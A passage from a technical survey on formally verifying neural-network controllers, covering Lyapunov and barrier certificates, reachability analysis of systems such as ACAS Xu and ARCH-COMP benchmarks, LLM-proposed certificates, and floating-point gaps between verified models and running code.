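| 0.05 to 0.95, and its mirror image | 0.0025 to 0.9025 | V′ ≤ −0.0004 |
| 0.95 to 1.2, and its mirror image | at least 0.9025 | V > 0.81 |

The verifier bounds all the alternatives together and discards a piece as soon as one alternative holds throughout that piece. If none does, the verifier splits the piece.

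The motion must also not point out of the box at any point on its sides where V ≤ c₂. When both conditions hold, every trajectory that starts in V ≤ c₂ enters V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there.

For models that advance in discrete time steps, the verifier compares V at the next state with V at the current one, so it does not need the gradient of V. But a single step could take the state outside the box, so the verifier must also prove that the next state lies inside it.

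### Barrier functions

Sometimes the goal is only to avoid certain states, such as those in which a robot hits a wall. A barrier function B meets these conditions:

- B ≥ 0 at every permitted starting state.
- B < 0 at every unsafe state.
- B′ > 0 wherever B = 0.

A trajectory can reach an unsafe state only if B falls from positive to negative, but B is increasing whenever it equals zero. In the one-variable example, B = 0.81 − x² has B′ = 0.31 at x = ±0.9, so a state that starts between those limits never passes them. This condition doesn't have to hold at the target, which isn't on the boundary. A barrier function does not prove that the state settles anywhere.

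The tutorial uses the condition B′ ≥ −αB wherever B ≥ 0, for some positive α. This lets B fall while it is large but forces any decrease to slow as B approaches zero. On a box, the condition becomes "B′ ≥ −αB or B < 0".

The condition for a control barrier function is weaker. At each state, at least one permitted action must keep the machine safe. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly and the permitted actions form a polygon or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the verifier needs to test only the corners. This shows that a safe action exists, but the neural controller may choose a different one. To guarantee that the controller itself is safe, the verifier has to put the controller's output into the equations.

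### Training against counterexamples

Someone still has to find V. The usual approach represents both V and the controller by neural networks and searches for them together:

1. An optimiser trains the two networks on sampled states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails.
2. A second search looks for states that violate the conditions, either with a solver or by gradient ascent from many starting points.
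3. The optimiser adds these counterexamples to its training data and continues.
4. When the search finds no more of them, a verifier tries to prove the conditions over the whole region. If it fails, the loop can start again.

In the one-variable example, suppose the loop starts with u = −x and tries to certify |x| ≤ 1.2. The search may find x = 1.1, where V rises at a rate of 0.51. Retraining could then change the controller to u = −2x, which gives V′ = −2x²(2 − x²). This is −1.9 at x = 1.1, and the whole region passes. But if the motor can't produce an action larger than 1, no controller can stop the state from moving outwards at x = 1.1, where x³ is 1.33, so the loop has to shrink the region.

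Only the last step gives a guarantee, so the earlier steps can use fast but unsound methods. The loop may never reach the last step, because removing one counterexample can create others. According to the tutorial, the loop typically needs a carefully designed starting point and may produce networks that are hard to verify.

Certified training addresses the second problem. It divides the region into boxes, computes the verifier's bound on each, and adjusts the network's weights to improve those bounds directly. Giraud and colleagues did something similar for power grids. The tutorial reports that, for a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane, a network trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

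### Early neural certificates

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) started from a classical linear controller and used dReal to find counterexamples in the loop. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out that neither this method nor a later one forces the controller's output at the target to be exactly the action needed to hold the system there, so the target may not be an equilibrium.

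A proof that leaves out the region around the target can miss a small error of this kind. If the one-variable controller outputs −x + 0.001, V still falls wherever |x| is between 0.1 and 0.9, so the proof succeeds, but the state settles near 0.001 instead of 0. This would hardly matter for many machines, but the claim of convergence to 0 is false. The two-stage method removes the error by subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the correct action.

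Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) worked in discrete time, found counterexamples by gradient search and used α,β-CROWN for the final proof. They also added a check that trajectories stay in the training box, so the certified region could extend to the sides of the box. Shi and colleagues (2024) applied certified training to the same type of problem. Both methods still require the user to choose the box in advance, and a bad choice limits the certified region.

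### Zubov's equation

A Lyapunov function can certify a region far smaller than the true region of attraction. Zubov's equation describes a function W that identifies the true region exactly:

∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x))

Here Ψ is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere. W is 0 at the target, stays below 1 inside the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its edge. In the one-variable example, W = x² solves the equation with Ψ = 2x² and reaches 1 at x = ±1, the edge of the region of attraction.

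Zubov's equation is a differential equation, so a PINN can learn to solve it. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Physics-informed neural network Lyapunov functions*, with dReal as the verifier. The proof is less demanding than those for the PINNs in earlier sections because the verifier checks only that W falls along trajectories, not that the network solves the equation accurately. If the network is inaccurate near the edge, the certified region shrinks, but the certificate remains valid.

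Another form of the theory gives a value of W to use as a training target. W can be set to tanh(aI), where a is a positive constant and I is a power of the distance from the target state, summed along the whole future trajectory. W is small for a trajectory that settles quickly. If the trajectory never settles, I is infinite and W = 1.

### The two-stage method

Li and colleagues use this theory to find a good starting point for the counterexample loop. Their training proceeds in two stages:

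1. The optimiser trains a controller and a Zubov-like function V on a mixture of states inside and outside the current estimate of the region. Random sampling would rarely provide such a mixture. For a cart that balances a pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box. The program also simulates trajectories regularly and enlarges the box to contain the ones that converge.

2. The counterexample loop removes the remaining violations, with a penalty that stops the level sets from changing much.

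The program simulates each trajectory for as little as 0.01 seconds and uses the network's estimate for the rest.

Both stages mattered on the cart and pole. Training without the first stage never produced a controller that passed even a test on simulated trajectories, and neither did random sampling. With the first stage alone, all the controllers passed this test, but the search for counterexamples always found violations of the Lyapunov condition.

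When α,β-CROWN finds a counterexample close to c₁ or c₂, it moves that limit to exclude the counterexample and continues. Narrowing the band makes the either/or condition easier to satisfy, so the pieces already verified remain valid. Earlier methods repeated the whole verification for each trial limit.

The table gives the average volume of the regions that each method found:

| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Two-stage method | Evidence for the two-stage region |
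| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 1.4 | 20 | 58 | Proof |
| Double integrator | 2 | 18 | 130 | 303 | Proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 71 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 217 | 306 | 1,169 | Proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | – | 0.93 | 306 | Proof |
| Planar vertical-take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 50 | 19,100 | No counterexample found |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 2.3 | 45 | 6.6 million | No counterexample found |
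| Ducted fan | 6 | – | – | 43,100 | No counterexample found |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | – | – | 1.2 billion | Simulated trajectories |

The abstract describes the regions as 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of the baselines, but for the double integrator the factor is only 2.3. The largest factors are less dramatic than they sound, because volume grows quickly with dimension. In six dimensions, a region 7.3 times wider in every direction has about 150,000 times the volume. For the cart and pole, the baseline of 0.93 comes from the only one of five training runs that succeeded. The older methods also treat discrete-time models, so they solved a slightly different problem. Even so, on every system, the two-stage method gave larger regions and succeeded in all five runs.

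Proofs become much harder as the number of state variables grows. α,β-CROWN needed about four seconds for each two-variable system, while dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours on the same controllers. For the four-variable cart-pole system, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no result. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the products of gradients and equations of motion in V′, which are hard to bound tightly with linear functions.

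They did not fully prove stability for any of the six-variable systems. For the planar quadrotor, they proved in 58 hours that V decreases throughout an extremely thin band just outside the level set V = 0.2. No trajectory can cross that band outwards, so a drone that starts inside the level set stays there. This is in effect a barrier certificate, and it does not show that the drone ever settles into a hover.

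For the 12-variable quadrotor, longer searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, but more than a million simulated trajectories converged. If the samples were independent, this suggests with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million starting states sampled the same way would fail to converge. It does not guarantee convergence from every state in the region.

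Some six-variable stability conditions, such as those in VNN-COMP's LSNC-ReLU benchmark, are much easier to prove, but that benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network.

### Accurate certificates and optimal control

A stability proof can tolerate an inaccurate V, but in optimal control the value of V can matter. The cost of a trajectory is the sum, over time, of a penalty Q(x) for being away from the target and a penalty for large actions. The value function V*(x), which is the lowest total cost from state x, satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation, and its gradient gives the best action at each state. If a PINN approximates V*, an engineer will want to know how much the resulting controller's total cost exceeds the lowest possible cost.

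Liu derives a limit, and the argument is easiest to follow for the simpler Lyapunov equation, ∇V·f = −ω. Here ω is a chosen penalty, and V(x) is the total penalty along the trajectory from x. The difference between an approximation V̂ and V equals the total of the residual along that trajectory. If the residual never exceeds ε times ω, its total can't exceed ε times the total penalty, so

|V̂ − V| ≤ εV

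In the one-variable example with ω = 2x², the true solution is V = −ln(1 − x²). The approximation V̂ = x² has a residual of 2x⁴, which is x² times ω. For |x| ≤ 0.3, ε is therefore 0.09, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 9%. The actual error at x = 0.3 is 4.6%.

The residual must be small relative to ω. A fixed limit on its size isn't enough, because a trajectory takes infinitely long to reach the target, so even a tiny residual can add up without limit. Liu gives an example for x′ = −x in which the residual stays below any chosen δ but its total is infinite.

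For the HJB equation, a residual of at most εQ gives the same relative error, and the network's controller costs at most a fraction 2ε/(1 − ε) more than the optimum. Liu tested both results on a pendulum with two state variables, using networks with one hidden layer:

| Hidden units | ε, Lyapunov | Time | ε, HJB | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 23 s | 0.0013 | 27 s |
| 200 | 0.000095 | 32 s | 0.0022 | 28 s |
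| 400 | 0.000033 | 120 s | 0.00022 | 132 s |
| 800 | 0.000018 | 487 s | 0.00014 | 654 s |

With 400 units, the controller's control cost is at most 0.044% above the optimum. This is a strong guarantee for two minutes of computing, though the problem is small and the networks are extreme learning machines, which are easy to train. The verifier checked the residual on a whole square of states, but a pendulum whose state starts near an edge can leave the square. The error bounds therefore apply only on level sets that fit inside the square, which excludes its corners.

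The Lyapunov version also assumes that the target is known to be stable, so it measures the accuracy of V̂ but cannot establish stability. The HJB version proves that the controller reaches the target if the approximation is positive around the target and bounded below on the level set.

### Certificates proposed by a language model

A certificate can also be an ordinary formula. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to propose the formula and, if the system has a controller, a formula for that too. Solvers such as Z3 and dReal then try to prove each condition within 30 seconds. If they can't, the language model writes a proof for Lean, the proof assistant that George and colleagues also used to check bounds for learned controllers. Counterexamples and error messages go back to the model, which has up to five attempts.

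One of their problems has two state variables:

x₁′ = x₂ + u₁

x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Neither action may exceed 1 in absolute value. The model generated the candidate barrier function B = 1 − x₁² − x₂² and the actions u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

Solvers quickly proved that the actions stay within their limits and that B is positive at the start and negative in the unsafe disc. The remaining condition, B′ > 0 on the circle B = 0, contains a cosine. dReal requires finite limits on the variables, which this problem lacks, and another solver ran out of time. Lean accepted the model's third proof, which is short enough to follow by hand. On the circle, the two actions together contribute at least 1 to B′, the cosine term cannot be negative, and the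 remaining terms subtract at most 0.7. So B′ ≥ 0.3, and the system never crosses the circle.

LLM2Cert proved 81 of 105 stability and safety problems, including 8 of 14 new ones with five to ten state variables. It proved 63 without any feedback. Five older programs were together applicable to 51 of the problems and reported success on 19, but only 11 of those results held when Cao and colleagues required the exact conditions to be met. In four of the eight failures, dReal had returned only "δ-sat", which is not a proof. LLM2Cert proved 40 of the 51, though it missed two that an older program had solved.

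A language model's mistakes cannot produce a false proof here, because the solvers and Lean check each condition in a form that the model cannot alter. The proofs still rely on the solvers, which settled 253 of the 296 conditions behind the 81 successes. Only the other 43 went through Lean's small proof checker.

The certificates and controllers in these results are short formulas with a structure that a proof can exploit, so the results do not show that neural controllers with ten state variables are easy to certify. As with the splines in the fluid proofs, replacing a network with something simpler makes verification easier. But if a machine already runs a neural controller, a proof about a different controller doesn't cover it.

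### When the search finds no certificate

The search for a certificate can fail even when the controller is safe. For a stable closed loop, theory guarantees under mild conditions that a Lyapunov function exists, but the search may not include it. The damped spring is stable, yet no function of the form ax₁² + bx₂² certifies it, because V′ is zero whenever the velocity is zero. Adding the term 2x₁x₂ fixed this in the earlier example. More complicated polynomials are not always enough, since Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026) found a stable polynomial system with two variables that has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

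A counterexample from the verifier rules out a candidate V, but it does not show that the system is unstable. For the spring and V = x₁² + 4x₂², the state with position 1 and velocity −0.5 is a counterexample because V rises there, yet the spring still comes to rest. The 12-variable quadrotor may be a similar case.

The search for a certificate often fails for reasons unrelated to the machine being controlled. LLM2Cert left 24 problems unsolved. In ten of them, Lean or the overall run reached its time limit; in six, the search never produced a readable candidate; and in one, the language model's provider limited the number of requests.

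Proving a controller unsafe requires showing that a trajectory from a permitted starting state reaches an unsafe one. For example, when the one-variable machine with a weak motor starts at x = 1.1, its state always moves outwards at a speed of at least 0.33, so it eventually passes any limit. For more complicated machines, simulation can often find such a trajectory. Without a certificate or a failing trajectory, the controller's safety remains unknown, and an engineer who needs a guarantee can try a smaller region, a different certificate or a simpler controller.

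## Computing every state a neural controller can reach

Reachability analysis lets an engineer calculate where the machine might go without needing a certificate. It starts with a set of possible initial states and, for each control step, computes a set that encloses every state the closed loop can reach. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the time covered.

Most controllers read the state at fixed intervals, for example every 0.1 seconds, and hold their action until the next reading. The calculation follows the same rhythm:

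1. The program encloses the current states in a simple set, such as a box.
2. A network verifier bounds the actions that the controller can choose for states in that set.
3. A rigorous solver encloses the machine's motion under all of those actions until the next reading, including the states in between.
4. The program checks the enclosed motion against the unsafe states and uses the final states as the starting set for the next step.

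The same calculation can prove that a machine arrives somewhere, if the whole enclosure at some time lies inside the goal.

### How boxes lose track of the state

Suppose a machine follows x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) with the controller u(k) = −0.5x(k), and x starts between −1 and 1. Each step halves x, so the exact set of reachable states has radius 0.5 after one step and about 0.001 after ten.

A program that stores only boxes computes x in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], then adds them to get [−1.5, 1.5]. Reaching 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5, but the controller outputs −0.5 at x = 1. Each later step makes the same error with a larger box, so after ten steps the radius is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and a very stable system appears unstable.

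Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes only delays the problem. With 100 boxes of radius 0.01, each radius still grows by 50% at every step, reaching 0.58 after ten steps and 33 after twenty.

Keeping the relation between u and x works much better. If CROWN proves that a neural controller's output stays within 0.01 of −0.5x, then the next state lies within 0.01 of 0.5x, and the radius after ten steps is about 0.021.

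### Zonotopes, star sets and Taylor models

A zonotope represents each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. In the example, x is ε₁ and u is −0.5ε₁, so their sum is exactly 0.5ε₁. If the input z of a ReLU unit ranges from −1 to 1, its output becomes 0.25 + 0.5z + 0.25ε₂, where the new symbol ε₂ covers the error of the straight-line approximation.

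If 100 units can switch in every step, a 50-step calculation adds 5,000 of these symbols, so programs merge the smaller ones and lose some of the dependence again. Zonotopes are also always convex and symmetric. Polynomial zonotopes can follow curved sets because they allow products and powers of the symbols, but some operations on them take more computation.

A star set describes states as c + Vα, where the numbers in α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. At a ReLU unit, the program can split the set exactly into an "on" piece and an "off" piece, both of which are star sets. Take a controller that computes u = −|x| from two ReLU units, with x between −1 and 1. The true range of x + u is [−2, 0]. Zonotopes give [−2, 1], because the x terms in the approximations of the two units cancel, which removes the dependence of u on x. Star sets give the exact range from two pieces, one for each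 sign of x. However, ten units that switch can produce 1,024 pieces in one step and about a million in two, and finding the limits of each piece requires solving linear programs.

Both representations handle linear motion well, but most machines have nonlinear equations. A Taylor model represents the state as a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus an interval for the remaining error. For x′ = −x, the polynomial x₀(1 − t + t²/2) is accurate to within 0.00017 over 0.1 seconds for any x₀ between −1 and 1. The polynomial preserves the dependence on x₀, so the next step can use it. High degrees take a lot of computation, since a polynomial of degree 4 in 12 variables has 1,820 terms and each state variable needs its own polynomial. With a low degree, the error interval has to cover more of the motion and, like a box, it doesn't record how that part depends on the starting state.

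### What the first proofs about ACAS Xu established

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system from the VNN-COMP benchmarks, is designed for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed its turn advice in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers later compressed an early version of the table about a thousandfold into 45 neural networks. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. Each network takes the distance, two angles and two speeds as input and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

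*Reluplex* (2017) used these networks as its main test case. It checked ten properties, each about a single run of one network. One property requires a turn when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Another requires that "no turn" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that the second property fails on 34 of the 45 networks.

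Neither kind of result shows whether aircraft will collide. A network can violate the second property and still choose a harmless option, because the property concerns only which option gets the worst score. A network that always orders a turn when a property requires one may still order it too late, or another of the 45 networks may reverse the turn a few seconds later.

### Collisions in the closed loop

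Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole system prevents collisions. They made the task easier for the controller by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight. They defined a collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

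Their program works backwards from the collisions. It divides the collision states into about 1.27 million pieces and, for each piece and each turn command, computes where the aircraft were one second earlier. The motion is linear for a fixed turn rate, so star sets make this step exact. The program then rounds the possible earlier states to a grid, runs the network on each grid point, and keeps only the states where the network gives that command. It repeats this until no states are left or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, outside the system's range. If the aircraft get that far apart, the program has found a complete path to a collision.

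It usually found one in less than a minute, and replaying the starting states without rounding showed that the original networks also cause collisions. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system's advice turned it back in, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses the less obvious ones. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions in 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, and about one in 21 million encounters when the altitude difference changed. In 150 million simulations at equal altitude, the fastest aircraft to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

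Bak and Tran's program took 32 minutes to prove safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers a version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid, so it applies to a real aircraft only if the aircraft's software rounds them too. The program also checks for collisions just once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, they get 2,400 feet closer between checks. The collision zone is only 1,000 feet wide, so they could in principle pass through it undetected. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

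Other closed-loop proofs also depend on narrow assumptions. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved that networks inspired by ACAS X, which give horizontal or vertical advice, are safe when the aircraft's motion stays within set bounds. Unsafe encounters could occur under wider bounds.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, removed the time limit for vertical advice. They started from an existing proof that any controller is safe forever if it always picks from a certain set of permitted actions. That leaves a question about a single run of a network, which is whether it ever picks an action outside the set. For an intruder in level flight, they tested eight networks, one for each kind of previous advice, and ignored "clear of conflict" outputs:

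- The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, in about 20 minutes each.
- The other six failed. Listing all their unsafe regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network and produced up to 49,428 regions.

In one failure, the system advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. The two proofs do not show that the whole system is safe, because it switches to another network whenever the advice changes.

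All of these networks are research prototypes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the open horizontal and vertical versions as proof-of-concept systems inspired by early ACAS X designs. The failures therefore do not show that equipment in service is unsafe.

### What the tools can prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that analyse closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), published in July, gives the latest results for neural controllers. It compares four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same 64-core server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models, and JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the machine. The fourth tool, immrax, solves a slightly different problem.

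The table gives the time each tool took to prove the full claim. A dash means that it reported no such proof.

| Problem | State variables | Time covered | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | 4 s | 0.6 s | 4 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | 20 | – | 67 s | 14 min |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 s | 20 | 9 s | 3 s | 66 s |
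| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | 7 min | 2 min | – |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 30 | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | 33 s | 58 min | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | – | – | – |
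| Cart and pole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | – | – | – |

The number of state variables does not predict difficulty very well. CORA handled the 12-variable quadrotor in half a minute, but nobody solved two problems with only four variables. Training also affects difficulty a great deal. CORA verified the second navigation controller, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, about 180 times faster than the first.

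The starting sets are often small. The unicycle's position varies by only 0.05 in each direction. For the quadrotor, six variables vary by 0.4 either way and the other six start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach had to cut this set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each range a hundredfold.

On the cart and pole, the controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, so small overestimates can accumulate over 500 steps. CORA proved the claim after each starting range was reduced to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

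The docking problem limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear limit. The starting set also leaves almost no margin, because at the corner nearest the target the highest starting speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting speeds in each direction. CORA's enclosure grew uncontrollably even though its simulated trajectories looked stable.

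The remaining two benchmarks are a 12-variable airplane and a vertical collision-avoidance system. For the airplane, three tools found a trajectory that breaks the limits. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending. The tools proved that it stays at least 100 feet from the intruder vertically for ten seconds at the slowest of four descent rates, and found violations at the two fastest. At the remaining rate, 22.5 feet per second, the result depends on which permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally, so a violation is not yet a collision.

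immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under this assumption the single-pendulum controller fails, although the other three tools proved it safe when it acts every 0.05 seconds. A proof therefore covers only the timing that it assumes.

Progress over the past year was modest. The 2025 competition used the same 12 benchmarks as the 2026 one (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*), and the four returning tools solved essentially the same problems in 2026. JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them. None of the controllers has more than a thousand units.

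### Controllers that use a camera

The controllers discussed so far read the state directly. A camera-based controller reads an image instead, and the same position on a road can produce very different images in sunshine, rain or shadow. To enclose the controller's actions, a verifier needs the set of all images the camera might record at each position, and nobody has a formula for that set. A box around one recorded image is a poor substitute because it lets each pixel change slightly on its own, which mostly produces meaningless speckle, and excludes an ordinary shadow moving across the road.

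Researchers therefore train a second network to stand in for the camera. It takes the state and a few extra numbers that describe the conditions, and returns an image. This network and the controller together form one larger network that maps states to actions, which reachability tools can analyse in the usual way.

In 2022, Sydney Katz and colleagues did this for a taxiing aircraft, using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic images. The extra inputs of a GAN are random noise, so if a proof holds for all noise values in a box, we still don't know which weather or lighting it covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses physical quantities as the extra inputs, so a box corresponds to a known range of conditions. Its image model reproduces unseen images more faithfully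 than the GANs, some of which have 130 times as many parameters.

The verification method was tested on a car that has to brake for an obstacle. The method divides the starting states into cells and counts a cell as resolved if it either proves the cell safe or finds a failing trajectory in it, so a resolved cell may be unsafe. For a greyscale camera simulated by a GAN, the best earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting states unresolved, and the new method resolved all of them. For colour images, which no one had verified before, it resolved over 80% with the new image model.

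As Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge, the results apply to a real car only as far as the image model is faithful. The simulator that produced the training images would also have to be faithful. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) sets an easier target, in which the artificial image only has to make the controller choose nearly the same action as the real one. For example, the sky can be the wrong colour if the controller ignores it. But the method trains on randomly sampled states, so the largest mismatch remains unknown.

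A perception contract assumes a limit on the error of the position that the camera system reports. The proof uses only that limit, so it doesn't need to model images. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a general sensor instead of a camera. In its example, a car drives along a road in a crosswind. At each step, the wind changes by at most 1, the car's sideways position changes by its sideways velocity plus the new wind, and the sensor's reading is off by at most 0.25. The controller then adjusts the velocity.

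A verifier shows that, whenever the last two readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's adjustment is within 1.25 of

older reading − 2 × newer reading

Substituting this into the equations of motion cancels the old position and velocity. The next position is the sum of the latest change in the wind (at most 1), the sensor errors (at most 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.75) and the network's deviation (less than 1.25), so it is always less than 3 from the centre of the road. The next reading is then below 3.25, so the verified property applies again, and the same reasoning holds at every later step.

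Whether a real camera meets the 0.25 limit in all conditions is a separate question, and testing on recorded images can give only statistical evidence that it does. Akinwande and colleagues consider existing formal models of perception either too simple to capture the variation in real images or too hard to verify in a closed loop.

### Reachable sets compared with certificates

Reachability analysis does not require finding a Lyapunov or barrier function, a search that might fail. However, the result covers only one set of starting states and a limited time, and Daggitt and colleagues note that performance falls quickly as systems or time spans grow.

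The two quadrotor results illustrate the trade-off between how much a proof covers and how hard it is to obtain. Li and colleagues could not use a Lyapunov function to prove that a 12-variable quadrotor settles from anywhere in a large region. CORA verified a different 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds, but its proof covers only five seconds of flight from a narrow range of starting states and does not rule out a crash after that.

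A finite calculation can sometimes cover all time. If the enclosure at a later control step fits inside the starting set, every later trajectory repeats behaviour that the program has already checked. In the halving example, the states lie in [−0.5, 0.5] after one step, which is inside the starting set [−1, 1], so they never leave that set. The box method cannot show this because its first enclosure is already larger than the starting set. The quadrotor cannot pass this test from its starting set because it has to climb from a height near 0 to a height near 1. An engineer could instead use reachability to show that the drone arrives in a small region around its hovering position, and a Lyapunov function to show that it stays there. This Lyapunov function is much easier to find because it has to work only near the target, where the motion is close to linear.

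## From the proved model to the program that runs

Most of the proofs described so far treat a network as a formula in exact real numbers. A drone or a simulation runs a program, and if that program computes a different function, a correct proof about the formula may not hold for the program. The term |p − û| in the first section's inequality is the gap between the program's output and the network's value in exact arithmetic.

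### Exported files and rescaled inputs

Engineers usually train a network as a program in a library such as PyTorch, then export it to a file, often in the ONNX format, for the verifier to read. George and colleagues warn that the file can describe a different function from the original program. Some exporters run the program once on a sample input and record only the operations from that run. Suppose a controller doubles its output whenever the speed exceeds 10, but the sample speed is 5. The exported file then leaves out the doubling. A verifier can correctly prove that the exported network's output never exceeds 1, while the real controller outputs 1.8 at a speed of 12.

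Mistakes with array shapes can be harder to notice. A network with three outputs, each with its own bias, produces a 3 × 3 table when it processes three inputs at once. A program that adds the biases along the wrong axis still returns nine plausible numbers. With four inputs, the sizes wouldn't match, and the program would stop with an error.

Preprocessing can also differ between the proof and the program. Networks usually take rescaled inputs, so a network for temperatures between 20 and 30°C might use z = (T − 25)/5, which runs from −1 to 1. If the sensor reports Fahrenheit, the same temperatures give z between 8.6 and 12.2, and a proof for z between −1 and 1 covers none of them. Even a small change, such as replacing 25 with 24 after recomputing the average from new data, puts temperatures above 29°C outside the proof.

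Rescaling changes derivatives too. If a PINN takes t/500 as its time input, its derivative with respect to that input is 500 times its derivative with respect to t. A verifier that omits this factor bounds the residual of a different equation.

The simplest remedy is to make the rescaling the first layer of the network, so that the verified claim is in physical units. Rescaling is a weighted sum plus a constant, which any of the bounding methods can handle. The sensor may still use the wrong units, but an engineer can compare the claimed range directly with the sensor's manual.

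### Rounding and the order of addition

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so a computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. As a result,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1. With 64-bit numbers, which keep 53 binary digits, both orders give 1.

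Every unit in a network adds up many terms, and programs add them in different orders. One processor may add them from left to right, while a GPU adds several groups in parallel and then combines the totals. The order can depend on the library, the hardware and how many inputs the program handles at once, and on some machines it varies from run to run.

Residuals are especially sensitive to rounding because their terms nearly cancel. Rounding alone can shift a 32-bit number near 100 by 0.000004, so the difference between two such numbers can be off by 0.000008. That error hardly matters for the Burgers certificate of 0.32, but it is far too large for the residual of 6 × 10⁻¹² in the Navier-Stokes proof of Cadiot and colleagues.

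### Counterexamples made from rounding errors

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding could overturn a verifier's claims. They tested MIPVerify, which encodes a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program and is complete in theory. Their networks recognised handwritten digits and small photographs, and the verifier had to prove that no small change to an image would change the answer. The attack had three steps:

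1. They darkened an image that the verifier had declared safe until it was only just safe.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer.
3. They added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept the changes that brought the network closer to a wrong answer.

They tried this on 64 images and five implementations of the same network in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. The implementation that uses the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, failed for 32 of the images. The other four each failed for between 8 and 18.

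CROWN's looser bounds protected it from this attack because it could not prove any of the borderline images safe. To fool CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to build a special network. The attack relied on the common verifier shortcut of merging layers whose ReLU units are always on into a single set of weights. The merged calculation gives the same result in exact arithmetic but rounds differently from the running program.

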